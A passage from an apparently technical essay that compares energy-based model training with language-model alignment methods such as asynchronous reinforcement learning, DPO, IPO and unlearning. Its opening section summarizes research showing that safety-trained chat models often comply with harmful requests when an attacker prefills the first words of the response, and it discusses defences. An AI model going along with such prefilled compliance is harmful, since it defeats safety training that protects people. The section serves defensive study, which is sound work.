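An EBM also depends on the distribution of starting states its sampler used in training. For a language model, the starting state is the text before the next token. During safety training, a response usually begins right after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. If a developer or an attacker writes the first words of the response, the model continues from a state that may have been rare in training.

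Xiangyu Qi and colleagues examined such states in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). They compared chat models with their base models, token by token, on answers to harmful requests. The two differed strongly in the first few tokens and much less afterward. A base model also became much safer when its response began with the opening words of a refusal. Chat models that reliably refused harmful requests often complied when the response began with a few words of compliance. Qi and colleagues called this shallow safety alignment. They tested small open models from 2023 and 2024, so their results do not show how deep the safety training of current models goes.

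The RLHF objective does not favor shallow training. Suppose a response has started badly, and from there the reference model switches to a refusal once in 100 times. If refusing earns a reward 1 higher than continuing, then at β = 0.1 the optimal policy multiplies the odds of refusal by about 22,000 and refuses more than 99 percent of the time. The optimal policy is therefore safe even after a bad start, provided that the reward model scores late refusals properly.

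Once a policy has learned to open with a refusal, training may never teach it to turn back after starting to comply, because it rarely starts to comply. If 99 percent of responses refuse from the first word, and one in 100 of the rest turns back, only one training response in 10,000 shows the behavior that training needs to reinforce. An energy function trained with short chains has a similar gap, because its chains supply no negative samples beyond the point where they stop.

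Qi and colleagues tried the remedy this account suggests by adding training examples in which a response begins harmfully and then turns to a refusal. The models became much harder to mislead with a compliant opening. In terms of the theorem, the added examples widen the starting distribution. Any account based on unfamiliar inputs predicts the same improvement, so the result does not prove a link to EBMs.

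Later work disagrees about what is missing. *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals* (Li and Kim, 2025) argues that competing training goals dilute the safety signal, and it gives the model a separate task of classifying requests as harmful or harmless. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), Jiawei Zhang and colleagues reinserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through a harmful response. The models then usually refused, even thousands of tokens in. So they could still recognize the harm at that point, but their refusal depended on a cue from the start of the response. This fits the idea of a remembered starting state better than the idea that safety training reaches only the first few words.

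Shallow safety training is the closer match of the two candidates. In both fields, training corrects only the states that its sampler visits, and more varied starting states help. But the similarity is limited to the starting state and does not extend to chain length, which is the more distinctive half of the finding. Sampling from the policy is exact, so there is no incomplete convergence, and a model that refuses from the normal start is not partway to some other distribution.

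### Looking for a peak at the training setting

Sampling temperature, T, is the closest equivalent to chain length that a developer can vary freely. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and renormalizes. Suppose the objective is optimized when the model favors answer A over answer B by nine to one, each answer is a single token, and both the sampling and the loss use T = 0.6. Training then produces those odds at T = 0.6, so the odds at T = 1 are only 9^0.6, or 3.7 to one, and the share of A drops from 90 to 79 percent. If training used T = 1 instead, sampling at 0.6 would raise the share to 97 percent. The learned parameters therefore depend on the temperature used in training, much as J depended on the sampling time.

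EBM researchers sometimes have to correct for a temperature they do not know. In *Training Energy-Based Models with Non-MCMC Samplers and Efficient Temperature Estimation*, Kubo and Goto (2025) train Boltzmann machines with a fast sampler, estimate its effective temperature, and adjust the model to match. A language model's developer sets the temperature and can record it.

Researchers could test for the memory effect by training several copies of one policy with on-policy reinforcement learning, using the same prompts, reward and KL penalty but sampling at temperatures of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. Each copy would then generate responses at every temperature from 0.4 to 1.4, and judges who had no part in the training would rate them. Finding that a copy does best at a particular temperature would prove little by itself, because lower temperatures often improve responses however the model was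 trained. The memory effect predicts that the best temperature moves with the training temperature, so if all the copies do best at 0.7, there is no such effect.

Two further comparisons would help to identify the cause. DPO on a fixed set of pairs never samples from the policy, so copies that differ only in a nominal training temperature should all perform best at the same sampling temperature. Some of the reinforcement learning runs could also start a share of their responses from partly written text, with openings of 5, 20 or 100 tokens. If quality and refusal rates drop only for openings longer than those in training, the starting state matters in the way the EBM theorem describes. If training on short openings also prevents the drop on long ones, the policy has learned something more general than its sampling procedure.

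## Persistent chains and stale responses

Persistent contrastive divergence (PCD) never restarts its chains, so their positions reflect earlier versions of the model as well as the current one. Something similar happens when a language model trains on responses that an earlier version of it generated.

### Chains that trail the model

*Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines using Approximations to the Likelihood Gradient* (Tieleman, 2008) adapted an idea that Radford Neal had applied to a different kind of network in 1992.

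1. Start as many chains as there are examples in a training batch, typically 100.
2. Compute the positive term from a batch of data.
3. Move every chain by one full Gibbs update, which redraws the hidden units given the visible ones and then the visible units given the hidden ones.
4. Compute the negative term from the states of the chains, and update the parameters.
5. Keep the states and return to step 2 with the next batch.

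This works if the parameters change slowly relative to how fast the chains mix. If each update shifts the model's probability for some state by δ, and each chain step multiplies the gap between chains and model by α, the gap settles at δ · α/(1 − α). The chains trail the model by 9 updates at α = 0.9 and by 499 at α = 0.998, the value in the three-state example.

In that example, suppose training lowers the probability of the spurious mode C from 0.5 to 0 in 500 equal updates and the mixing rate stays the same. At the end, 32 percent of the chains are still in C, so training keeps raising C's energy even though it is already high enough. If training spreads the same change over 5,000 updates, only 5 percent are still in C. The error depends on the learning rate multiplied by the mixing time, and the mixing time tends to grow during training.

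Tieleman compared PCD with CD-1 and CD-10 at equal training times, tuning the learning rate separately for each method. A PCD update takes about as long as a CD-1 update, while a CD-10 update takes about four times as long. On handwritten digits, PCD gave the best likelihood and classification results. On artificial images of rectangles and triangles, CD-10 did better in short runs, but PCD did better in long ones.

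PCD was not the best method on outlines of horses. The horse model had about 20 times as many connections as the one for the artificial images, so the same training time allowed far fewer updates. Tieleman conjectured that PCD would perform best with more training time.

Another experiment used a model with 25 units, small enough to compute the exact gradient. PCD and exact training both reached a test log-likelihood of about −5.15, so the chains' lag had no visible effect there.

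### Fast weights

PCD also worked at learning rates that should have been too high. Tieleman and Hinton (2009), in *Using Fast Weights to Improve Persistent Contrastive Divergence*, explained this by showing that learning itself moves the chains. If R is the distribution of the chains' current states and p_0 that of the data, a PCD update follows the gradient of

KL(p_0 ‖ p_θ) − KL(R ‖ p_θ).

This resembles the contrastive divergence objective, but R does not depend on the current parameters, so the update omits no term. The second divergence pushes the model away from wherever the chains are. If 60 percent of the chains but only 40 percent of the data are in some mode, training raises the energy of that mode until enough chains escape. The mode's energy then stays too high for a while, which keeps those chains from returning.

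Pushing the model away from its chains harms the fit but speeds up mixing. The benefit disappears when the learning rate falls, which is when the final adjustments require accurate samples. Tieleman and Hinton therefore added a second set of parameters, the fast weights, which affect only the energy that the chains use. The fast weights follow the same gradient as the regular ones, but their learning rate stays constant and they shrink by 5 percent after each update, so half of any change disappears within 14 updates. The final model does not include the fast weights.

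Training with fast weights reached the same performance as PCD in about a quarter of the time. In 150-second runs, the classification error on handwritten digits was 10.4 percent with simple settings and 8.8 percent when the fast learning rate increased during the run. The advantage shrank in longer runs, and fast weights slightly worsened the result for a small model with plenty of training time.

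### Replay buffers for images

In *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*, Du and Mordatch (2019) used a replay buffer to train deep image models. At each update, 95 percent of the chains start from a stored sample and the rest from random noise. Each chain runs for a fixed number of Langevin steps, and its end point goes into the buffer. Because of the fresh starts, a sample has been through at most 20 rounds of Langevin steps on average, whereas a PCD chain continues indefinitely.

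On small photographs, Du and Mordatch's model had a Fréchet inception distance of 40.6, compared with 65.9 for PixelCNN, an autoregressive image model, and 21.7 for a strong generative adversarial network. They found that chains took a very long time to explore a single trained model. Sampling jointly from the last ten saved versions improved the distance to 38.2. Old versions can therefore help generate varied images, even though their samples give the wrong gradient for the current model.

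### Weighting chains by the Jarzynski equality

If the modes are so far apart that chains never cross between them, neither a lower learning rate nor a buffer of old samples corrects the proportions. Carbone, Hua and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Training of Energy-Based Models Using Jarzynski Equality*, gave each chain a weight to correct them. The Jarzynski equality is a result from physics about systems that change too fast to stay in equilibrium. Each chain carries a number A, which starts at zero. When an update changes the energy, A changes by approximately

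E_old(y) − E_new(y),

where y is the chain's current state. Further terms correct for the finite size of the Langevin steps. The exact negative term is then an average over the chains, each weighted by exp(A):

𝔼_{y∼p_θ}[∇E_θ(y)] = 𝔼[exp(A) · ∇E_θ(y)] / 𝔼[exp(A)].

Suppose two modes are equally probable and each contains half the chains. An update then raises the energy of the first mode by log 3, so its probability should fall to 0.25. With PCD, half the chains are still in that mode. Weighting reduces the influence of each of those chains to a third of what it was, so their share becomes (0.5/3)/(0.5/3 + 0.5) = 0.25.

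Each chain's weight depends only on the path that chain took, so computing it doesn't require the sum over all paths that rules out ordinary importance weighting for contrastive divergence. The average of exp(A) also estimates how much the partition function has changed since training began.

Carbone and colleagues tested their method, which weights the chains, on data from two normal distributions in 50 dimensions, so far apart that no chain crossed between them. Their method, PCD and CD all found the two centers, but only their method recovered the relative sizes of the modes. PCD put nearly all the probability in one mode because its chains couldn't move to match the data. If the data are split 70 to 30 and the chains 50 to 50, every update lowers the energy of the larger mode relative to the smaller, and the updates never stop because the chains stay split 50 to 50. CD's chains start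 at the data, so they always have the data's proportions, even when the model's are wrong.

The same happened with images of the digits 2, 3 and 6 in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1. PCD generated all three digits but in the wrong proportions, and weighting the chains corrected the proportions. On small photographs, the Fréchet inception distance was 38.3 with PCD, 36.4 with PCD and altered copies of the training images, and 30.2 with weighted chains. Training took 36 hours with the weights and 34 without.

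The weights become uneven as training proceeds, and a few chains can come to dominate the average. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²,

where the w are the weights. Four chains with equal weights have an ESS of 4, but with weights of 8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 the ESS is only 1.08. When the ESS falls too low, Carbone and colleagues copy chains in proportion to their weights and then reset all the weights to one. The digit experiment needed this only once. Copying cannot place a chain in a mode where none exists, so the method still depends on good coverage at the start.

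### Where old responses come from

In preference training, the simplest source of old responses is a data set that the developer regenerates at intervals. Lanchantin and colleagues call this semi-online DPO in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), where s is the number of updates between refreshes. The method is fully online at s = 1. At s = 100, the responses are up to 99 updates old, and 49.5 on average. Semi-online DPO performed about as well as fully online DPO in their experiments, so training can use somewhat old responses and still keep most of the advantage over offline training.

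Asynchronous reinforcement learning trains on old responses to save time. Response lengths vary widely, so a synchronous system leaves processors idle while it waits for the longest response in a batch. An asynchronous system keeps generating responses while another part updates the policy. The lag, or staleness, of a response is the number of updates between the version of the policy that generated it and the version trained on it.

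*Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of how much lag language models tolerate. Online DPO was the most robust to old responses of the algorithms tested, and larger policies were more robust than smaller ones. Asynchronous training of an 8-billion-parameter chatbot was about 40 percent faster than synchronous training and matched its final performance.

The DPO loss may explain why the method tolerates stale responses. Its optimum need not depend on which policy generated the pairs, and the gradient from each pair shrinks as training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other. Reinforcement learning has neither property by default, because its update is an average over responses from the current policy.

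A replay buffer keeps responses for even longer. In *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025), Bartoldson and colleagues used many generators to fill such a buffer and chose training responses from it by reward or recency. They replaced the usual reinforcement learning objective with one that tolerates old data. For the optimal RLHF policy π*, log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β is the same for every response to a prompt. Trajectory balance penalizes squared deviations from this equality, so the penalty is zero at the optimum whichever policy wrote the responses. The paper reports speedups of four times or more, and accuracy that stayed high as asynchrony increased. The buffer must still contain the kinds of response that need correction, as must the dataset used for DPO.

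### The lag at which training fails

Most studies from 2026 use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. These studies compute rewards by checking answers to mathematics problems, so errors in a reward model do not affect the results.

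In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with fixed lags. Training was stable without lag. With lags of 8, 16 and 32 updates, reward and accuracy collapsed after about 220, 150 and 130 updates respectively and did not recover. In *Stale but Stable* (2026), a run with a lag of 1 stayed near 0.30 on a benchmark. A run with a lag of 8 rose to 0.34 and then fell to 0.14 by step 449, so a short experiment could have favored the larger lag.

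Whether training collapses depends as much on the learning rate as on the lag, so no single lag marks the limit. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied both on models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They sent new parameters to the generators every S updates, so the lag rose from 0 to S − 1 and then returned to 0. The table shows the update at which training collapsed, which was the same for both models.

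| Updates between refreshes (S) | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 · 10⁻⁷ | 2 · 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Training was stable when the lag S times the learning rate was at most 1.6 · 10⁻⁶ and collapsed when it was 3.2 · 10⁻⁶ or more. Longer runs at S = 32 narrowed the boundary to between 2.56 · 10⁻⁶ and 3.2 · 10⁻⁶. Doubling the lag therefore requires roughly halving the learning rate. PCD has the same condition, with the mixing time in place of the lag, because in both cases the error depends on how far the parameters move before the samples reflect the change.

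In the unstable runs, the time to collapse depended only on the learning rate, but this second pattern is less certain. Song and colleagues could detect a collapse only when the generators received new parameters, so at S = 32 the earliest possible reading was 32. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, collapse came sooner with larger lags. A lower learning rate can also merely delay a collapse, so a run has to continue well past the expected collapse time before anyone can call it stable.

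Old responses can make updates reinforce one another. Suppose half of a group's responses are correct when the generator writes them, but a few updates later the policy always answers correctly. A fresh group would have equal rewards and produce no gradient, but the old group still moves the policy in the same direction as before. Xu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity of consecutive gradients, which is near zero when successive updates point in unrelated directions. The similarity stayed near zero without lag, but with a lag of 8 it rose sharply around update 180, some 40 updates before the collapse.

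Song and colleagues found that near the boundary, the similarity could stay low until just before the collapse, so the warning comes late. They also point out that old responses may not always reinforce past updates. Their theory bounds the size of the error but not its direction.

Smaller lags can still slow learning. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found that early progress was slower when training accepted older responses. It divides the lag into the part that builds up while a response is being written and the part that builds up while the finished response waits for training. Developers can reduce the second part through scheduling, without interrupting long responses. Controlling staleness improved results on six mathematics benchmarks compared with accepting every response, and kept the time savings of asynchronous training.

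*DORA* (2026), which describes a large asynchronous training system, argues that a small lag has almost no effect on quality. Fresh responses were correct more often than those with a lag of 1 (58.9 versus 55.6 percent), but the difference vanished when *DORA* compared problems of equal difficulty. Hard problems need longer responses, which are more likely to be unfinished when an update arrives. The median length was 1,495 tokens for the older responses and 1,015 for the fresh ones.

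This result shows that a policy one update old produces responses about as good as the current policy's, which is unsurprising when each update improves accuracy by only about a tenth of a percentage point. It does not test whether learning from old responses destabilizes training. It also shows a risk in discarding responses by age, which would remove a disproportionate share of long answers to hard problems.

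### Importance weights and clipping

Importance weighting, one of the remedies for mismatched software, can also correct for old responses. If an older policy μ generated the response, its weight is w = π_θ(y|x)/μ(y|x). For a language model, multiplying the ratios for the individual tokens gives this weight exactly. But small differences compound over a long response. A ratio of 0.99 for each token gives a weight of about 0.00004 after 1,000 tokens, so the response contributes almost nothing to the update.

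Random differences also do harm, by reducing the effective sample size. With differences of 0.01 per token, as in the rounding example, the variance of log w over 1,000 tokens is 0.1, and the effective sample size is about exp(−0.1), or 90 percent of the batch. With differences of 0.05, the variance is 2.5 and the effective sample size is only 8 percent of the batch.

In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed this during training. With a lag of 10 updates, the effective sample size collapsed, then the divergence between the two policies grew rapidly and accuracy fell. This happened even though they capped each response's weight at 8, which delayed collapse longer than any other cap or filter they tried.

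Capping the weights, also called clipping or truncation, reduces variance but introduces bias. Suppose one kind of response has a probability of 0.01 under the old policy and 0.2 under the current one, and it earns a reward of 1 while all others earn 0. Its correct weight is 20, which gives the right average reward, 0.01 · 20 = 0.2. With a cap of 8, the average falls to 0.08. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) of each estimate.

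| Number of old responses | Exact weights | Weights capped at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The capped estimate is better with 100 responses because the exact one depends on how many of them happen to be the rare kind. With 10,000 responses, chance matters much less, but the bias from the cap remains. The cap also reduces the weight of responses that have become much more probable, so the update is most distorted when the policy is changing fast.

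GRPO normally clips each token's ratio separately. A token stops contributing once its ratio has moved beyond a set range in the direction of the update. Ratios for single tokens stay much closer to one than ratios for whole responses, so the variance is lower. But a token's ratio does not correct for changes in the probability of the text before it, which adds bias even when no ratio reaches the limit.

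Huang and colleagues kept the cap on whole responses and added two corrections. They multiplied the learning rate by the square root of the ratio of the effective sample size to its value in on-policy training, so losing three quarters of the effective sample halves the learning rate. They also replaced the average-reward baseline with one that minimizes the variance of the weighted update. The table compares the results with synchronous training.

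| Task | Lag | Synchronous accuracy | Asynchronous accuracy | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 37% |
| MATH-500, competition problems | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 31% |
| AIME 2025, with external tools | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 60% |

In the third task, responses ran up to 12,000 tokens, and a cap alone failed at a lag of only 2. With both corrections, training on mathematics problems remained stable even at a lag of 128, although the time savings leveled off at a lag of 10. The largest tolerable lag therefore depends on response length and the correction used, as well as the learning rate.

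Xu and colleagues' remedy, gradient alignment control, changes the direction of the update without changing the importance weights. If consecutive gradients are too similar, it shrinks the part of the new gradient that lies along the previous one. For a similarity of 0.2 and a target of 0.05, this part shrinks to a quarter of its size. If the similarity is extreme, the method skips the update. It stabilized training at large lags. The method limits how much consecutive updates reinforce each other, but it does not make old responses representative of the current policy.

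### Responses do not get trapped

The weights in the Jarzynski method and the importance weights used for language models both multiply an old sample's influence by how much its probability has changed. In both fields, a low effective sample size is a warning, and a lower learning rate helps because it gives the samples time to catch up with the model. Song and colleagues varied the lag directly and found the tradeoff that the theory of PCD suggests, which is good evidence for a shared cause.

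Persistent chains differ from stale responses because they can get trapped. A PCD chain may remain in one mode for thousands of updates, and nobody knows in advance how long it will take to leave. An outdated policy still draws each response independently from its whole distribution, and the developer can record exactly how old that policy is. Copying the latest parameters to the sampler makes the next responses current, while a persistent chain still has to move to the new distribution after the energy changes. If the chain cannot cross between two modes, no positive learning rate is small enough for it to keep up with the model.

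Large updates also have opposite effects in the two fields. In PCD, they help by pushing chains out of a mode, and Tieleman and Hinton added fast weights to keep this effect. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the old responses in a batch don't change when the policy does, so a large update only increases the mismatch between them and the policy.

A response that spans several versions of the policy comes closest to a persistent chain. In Huang and colleagues' system, generators receive new parameters while they are still writing, so the end of a response may come from a newer policy than the beginning. Like a persistent chain, the response continues under the new model from a state the old one produced. However, a Gibbs update can revise any part of that state, while a language model cannot change the tokens it has already written. The response also soon ends, and the next one starts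 again from the prompt.

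## Training that degrades while its own measures improve

When asynchronous training collapses, the reward drops and the developer can stop the run. Other runs go wrong while the number the developer watches keeps improving. That number was usually the reconstruction error for Boltzmann machines, and in preference training it is often the loss or the gap between chosen and rejected responses.

### Likelihood that rises and then falls

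The likelihood of a Boltzmann machine depends on Z, which is hard to compute, so researchers tracked the reconstruction error instead. This error is the difference between a training example and the result of one Gibbs step started from it. CD-1 already takes this step, so measuring the error requires almost no extra computation.

Fischer and Igel (2010), in *Empirical Analysis of the Divergence of Gibbs Sampling Based Learning Algorithms*, compared reconstruction error with the likelihood on small artificial data sets, including bars and stripes, 4-by-4 images in which either every row or every column has a single color. They trained restricted Boltzmann machines with CD, PCD and the fast-weight version of PCD. All three methods could make the likelihood fall steadily during training, especially when the data were hard for the machine to learn. The reconstruction error did not rise when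 the likelihood fell.

In *Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2014), Fischer and Igel show such runs from start to finish on the bars-and-stripes dataset, using 16 hidden units, no weight decay and 25 runs per setting. With short sampling chains, the likelihood peaked and then declined for the rest of the 20,000 updates. Lengthening the chains from 1 step toward 100 raised the peak and reduced the decline.

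The optimizer was another possible cause of the decline in likelihood. Earlier work had found that most components of a CD update have the right sign even when their size is wrong, so Fischer and Igel (2011), in *Training RBMs Based on the Signs of the CD Approximation*, tried an optimizer that uses only the signs. The likelihood still declined on bars and stripes and on a second hard data set. With the exact gradient, the same optimizer learned good models of all four test data sets within a few updates, which suggests that the biased samples caused the decline.

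### How growing weights hide the damage

A machine with one visible and one hidden unit shows why the reconstruction error misleads. Suppose each unit copies the other's state with probability σ(a), where a grows with the weight between them. The visible unit is then on half the time under the model, whatever a is. Its bias is the parameter that sets how often it turns on. If the unit is on in 70 percent of the data, the exact gradient for the bias is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.

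A CD-1 chain flips the visible unit with probability c = 2 · σ(a) · (1 − σ(a)). After one step, the unit is on in a fraction 0.7 − 0.4c of the chains, so the CD-1 gradient is only 0.4c.

| a | Reconstructions that differ from the data | CD-1 gradient | Exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 0.084 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1.3% | 0.0053 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.009% | 0.00004 | 0.2 |

The reconstruction error falls more than 2,000-fold from the first row to the last, although the visible unit's distribution is equally wrong in all three rows. The gradient that should correct that distribution shrinks by the same factor. A low reconstruction error can mean either that the model fits the data or that the chain hardly moves.

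In a larger machine, large weights push the units' probabilities toward zero or one, which slows the chain. The negative samples then stay closer to the data and miss the probability that builds up elsewhere. This makes the next update more biased, which may enlarge the weights further and slow the chain again. The likelihood rises at first because the weights are small early in training and the chains mix quickly.

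An alternative to measuring the reconstruction error is to estimate the likelihood. Annealed importance sampling does this by moving samples in stages from a simple distribution to the model's, but it takes much more computation. *Investigating Convergence of Restricted Boltzmann Machine Learning* (2010) tested annealed importance sampling as a stopping criterion and found that it could fail too. The paper also found that a suitable learning rate produced good models without extra regularization, though faster learning carried a higher risk of divergence.

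*A Neighborhood-Based Stopping Criterion for Contrastive Divergence* (Romero Merino, Mazzanti Castrillejo and Delgado Pin, 2017) proposes a criterion that requires less computation. It divides the geometric mean of the training examples' probabilities by the total probability of those examples and their neighbors, the states that differ from them in at most d units. Z appears in both and cancels. Suppose two training examples have probabilities of 0.4 each and their neighbors 0.1 in total. The ratio is 0.4/0.9, or 0.44. If training changes the two examples' probabilities to 0.7 and 0.1, the ratio falls to 0.29, although their total is still 0.8.

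The criterion detects when probability concentrates on a few training examples, which Romero Merino and colleagues regard as typical of CD. Training should stop when the ratio peaks. But the right d varies by problem, and a small neighborhood cannot reveal a distant spurious mode.

### Weight decay, energy penalties and limits on steepness

Weight decay counters the loop directly by keeping the weights small. In the 2014 experiments on bars and stripes, a decay coefficient of 0.0005 prevented the decline. A coefficient ten times smaller did not, and one a hundred times larger kept the likelihood low throughout training. A developer who cannot compute the likelihood has no easy way to choose the right coefficient.

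For deep networks, a common remedy penalizes the energies themselves. Du and Mordatch added the squares of the energies of data and samples to the loss in their image models. Writing E⁺ for the energy of a data item and E⁻ for that of a negative sample, the loss for one pair is

E⁺ − E⁻ + α · ((E⁺)² + (E⁻)²).

This loss has no minimum without the penalty, because the gap E⁻ − E⁺ can always grow. The penalty creates a minimum at E⁺ = −1/(2α) and E⁻ = 1/(2α), where the gap is 1/α.

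Du and Mordatch also used spectral normalization to limit how steep the energy could be. Spectral normalization divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any input. If this keeps the whole network's steepness to at most 1, two images at a distance of 10 can differ in energy by at most 10, so one can be at most about 22,000 times as probable as the other. The limit also prevents large jumps in Langevin dynamics, as does clipping the gradient in each sampling step.

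Such limits reduce the network's capacity. Du and colleagues trained the energy to be easier to sample from, and could then drop spectral normalization and gradient clipping. They could also add self-attention and layer normalization, standard components that researchers had left out of earlier EBMs because they made training unstable. Better negative samples therefore partly replaced restraints on the energy.

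### DPO when one response always wins

DPO has no chain to slow down, but its loss can also keep falling without limit. Suppose that judges prefer A to B with probability p, and let Δ be the increase in the log-odds of A over B relative to the reference model. The average DPO loss is

−p · log σ(βΔ) − (1 − p) · log σ(−βΔ).

The derivative of the loss with respect to Δ is β · (σ(βΔ) − p), which is zero when βΔ = log(p/(1 − p)). For p = 0.9, the implicit rewards settle at a gap of 2.2. For p = 1, the derivative is negative at every finite Δ, so the loss approaches its minimum of zero only as the gap goes to infinity and the odds of B to A go to zero.

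This happens for every positive β. In RLHF with a fixed, bounded reward, a larger β keeps the optimal policy closer to the reference model, but here β affects only how fast the policy moves away. To reach a loss of 0.01, the log-odds must rise by 4.6 at β = 1 and by 46 at β = 0.1, and in both cases the gradient continues to push them higher.

Most preference data sets contain a single judgment per pair, so the observed p is 1 for every pair, even those on which a second judge would have chosen differently. Azar and colleagues made this argument in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2023). In theory, a separate reward model has the same infinite target, but they suggest that the target does less harm there in practice because reward models tend to underfit, which keeps the rewards finite and lets the KL penalty work.

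Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one. In a common notation, the loss for a pair is (βΔ − 1)². If A wins with probability p, the average is

p · (βΔ − 1)² + (1 − p) · (βΔ + 1)²,

and its minimum is at βΔ = 2p − 1.

| How often A wins | DPO's target for βΔ | IPO's target for βΔ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.8 |
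| 99% | 4.6 | 0.98 |
| 100% | Infinite | 1 |

When A always wins, β again determines how far the policy shifts toward A, because IPO multiplies the odds of A to B by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

IPO and the energy penalty have the same form. With x = βΔ, the IPO loss is 1 − 2x + x², which rewards widening the gap and penalizes its square. The EBM loss above, with E⁺ = −E⁻ and a gap of G, is −G + α · G²/2. At α = 1, this is half the IPO loss with G in place of x, apart from a constant. But the energy penalty also holds each energy near a fixed level. IPO fixes only the gap, so the probabilities of both responses can still fall together.

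### Overoptimization without a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO, IPO and SLiC on summarizing Reddit posts. SLiC's loss is max(0, 1 − βΔ), so a pair stops affecting training once its gap Δ reaches 1/β. The experiments used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against those in the data set.

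For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model increased. Runs with a weak KL constraint performed best after a quarter of the data and got worse over the rest of the first pass. No pair had been repeated by then, so memorizing repeated pairs cannot explain the decline.

The smallest model deteriorated almost at once. IPO reached lower KL divergences at the same β, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with it showed little or no decline. SLiC did about as badly as DPO, even though it has a finite target like IPO. One likely reason is that when updates on other pairs push a pair's gap past the target, SLiC does nothing, whereas IPO pulls the gap back.

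The training statistics predicted quality poorly. Among models of the same size, the win rate had no discernible relationship with the loss or with implicit reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. The log-probability of held-out chosen responses was ambiguous, because as it fell, the win rate first rose and then declined.

Response length accounted for part of the problem. It explained more of the implicit reward in the smaller models, which suggests that weak models rely on simple features. But correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

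Another 2024 study, *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, by Angelica Chen and colleagues, measured how often a trained model assigns a higher probability to the chosen response than to the rejected one. This share, which they call ranking accuracy, was below 60 percent for most of the preference-trained models they tested on common data sets.

DPO can greatly reduce its loss on a preference pair without correcting the policy's ranking. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability 20 higher than the chosen one. At β = 0.1, shifting this difference by 15 toward the chosen response lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.20. The implicit reward now ranks the pair correctly, but the policy still gives the rejected response a log-probability 5 higher. The policy's ranking reverses only when the loss falls below 0.13.

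Low ranking accuracy is not necessarily a failure, because the optimal RLHF policy keeps part of the reference model's ranking. For example, it may rightly leave a long, excellent answer less probable than a short, mediocre one. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated the accuracy that a perfectly optimized policy would reach, and found that real models fell well short of it. They also found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the policy was near the reference model, but this relationship broke down as the policy moved away.

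Later work has made the weak link between training measures and model quality less surprising. In the Hamiltonian-cycle experiment, an implicit reward ranked nearly all pairs correctly while the policy produced no correct answers. In Mouiche and Bahi's comparison of methods, those with the widest gaps also had the heaviest losses for unrelated responses.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), by Audrey Huang and colleagues, proposes a way to prevent this degradation by changing one line of DPO. It replaces the implicit reward β · log ρ with β · (ρ + log ρ), where ρ is π_θ/π_ref, so that a large reward requires a much smaller change in probability. To reach an implicit reward of 5 at β = 0.1, DPO has to make a response exp(50) times as probable as it was under the reference model, while the new method, χPO, needs a factor of only about 46. In summarization experiments, χPO performed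 much better than DPO when β was small or training continued for several epochs.

### Why purely negative updates run away

In a softmax, the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. The gradient therefore shrinks as training raises the probability, reaching 0.01 at p = 0.99, and grows as training lowers it, reaching 0.99 at p = 0.01. The log-probability cannot rise above zero, but it has no lower limit.

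Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model forget particular texts. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training to lower the log-probability of those texts. Its objective keeps improving after the model has forgotten them, while the model loses the ability to write anything sensible.

Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024). NPO keeps only the rejected half of a DPO pair, with the loss

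−(2/β) · log σ(−β · log ρ).

The gradient of negative preference optimization (NPO) is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by 2ρ^β/(1 + ρ^β), where ρ is the ratio of the model's probability to the reference model's. This weight is 1 at the start of training. At β = 0.1, it is 0.54 when the log-probability has fallen by 10 and 0.013 when it has fallen by 50. As β approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

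On TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors, earlier methods struggled to forget even 10 percent of the data. NPO-based methods were the first to give reasonable results at 50 percent or more. The best versions also trained the model on data it should remember, so NPO's weight explains only part of the improvement.

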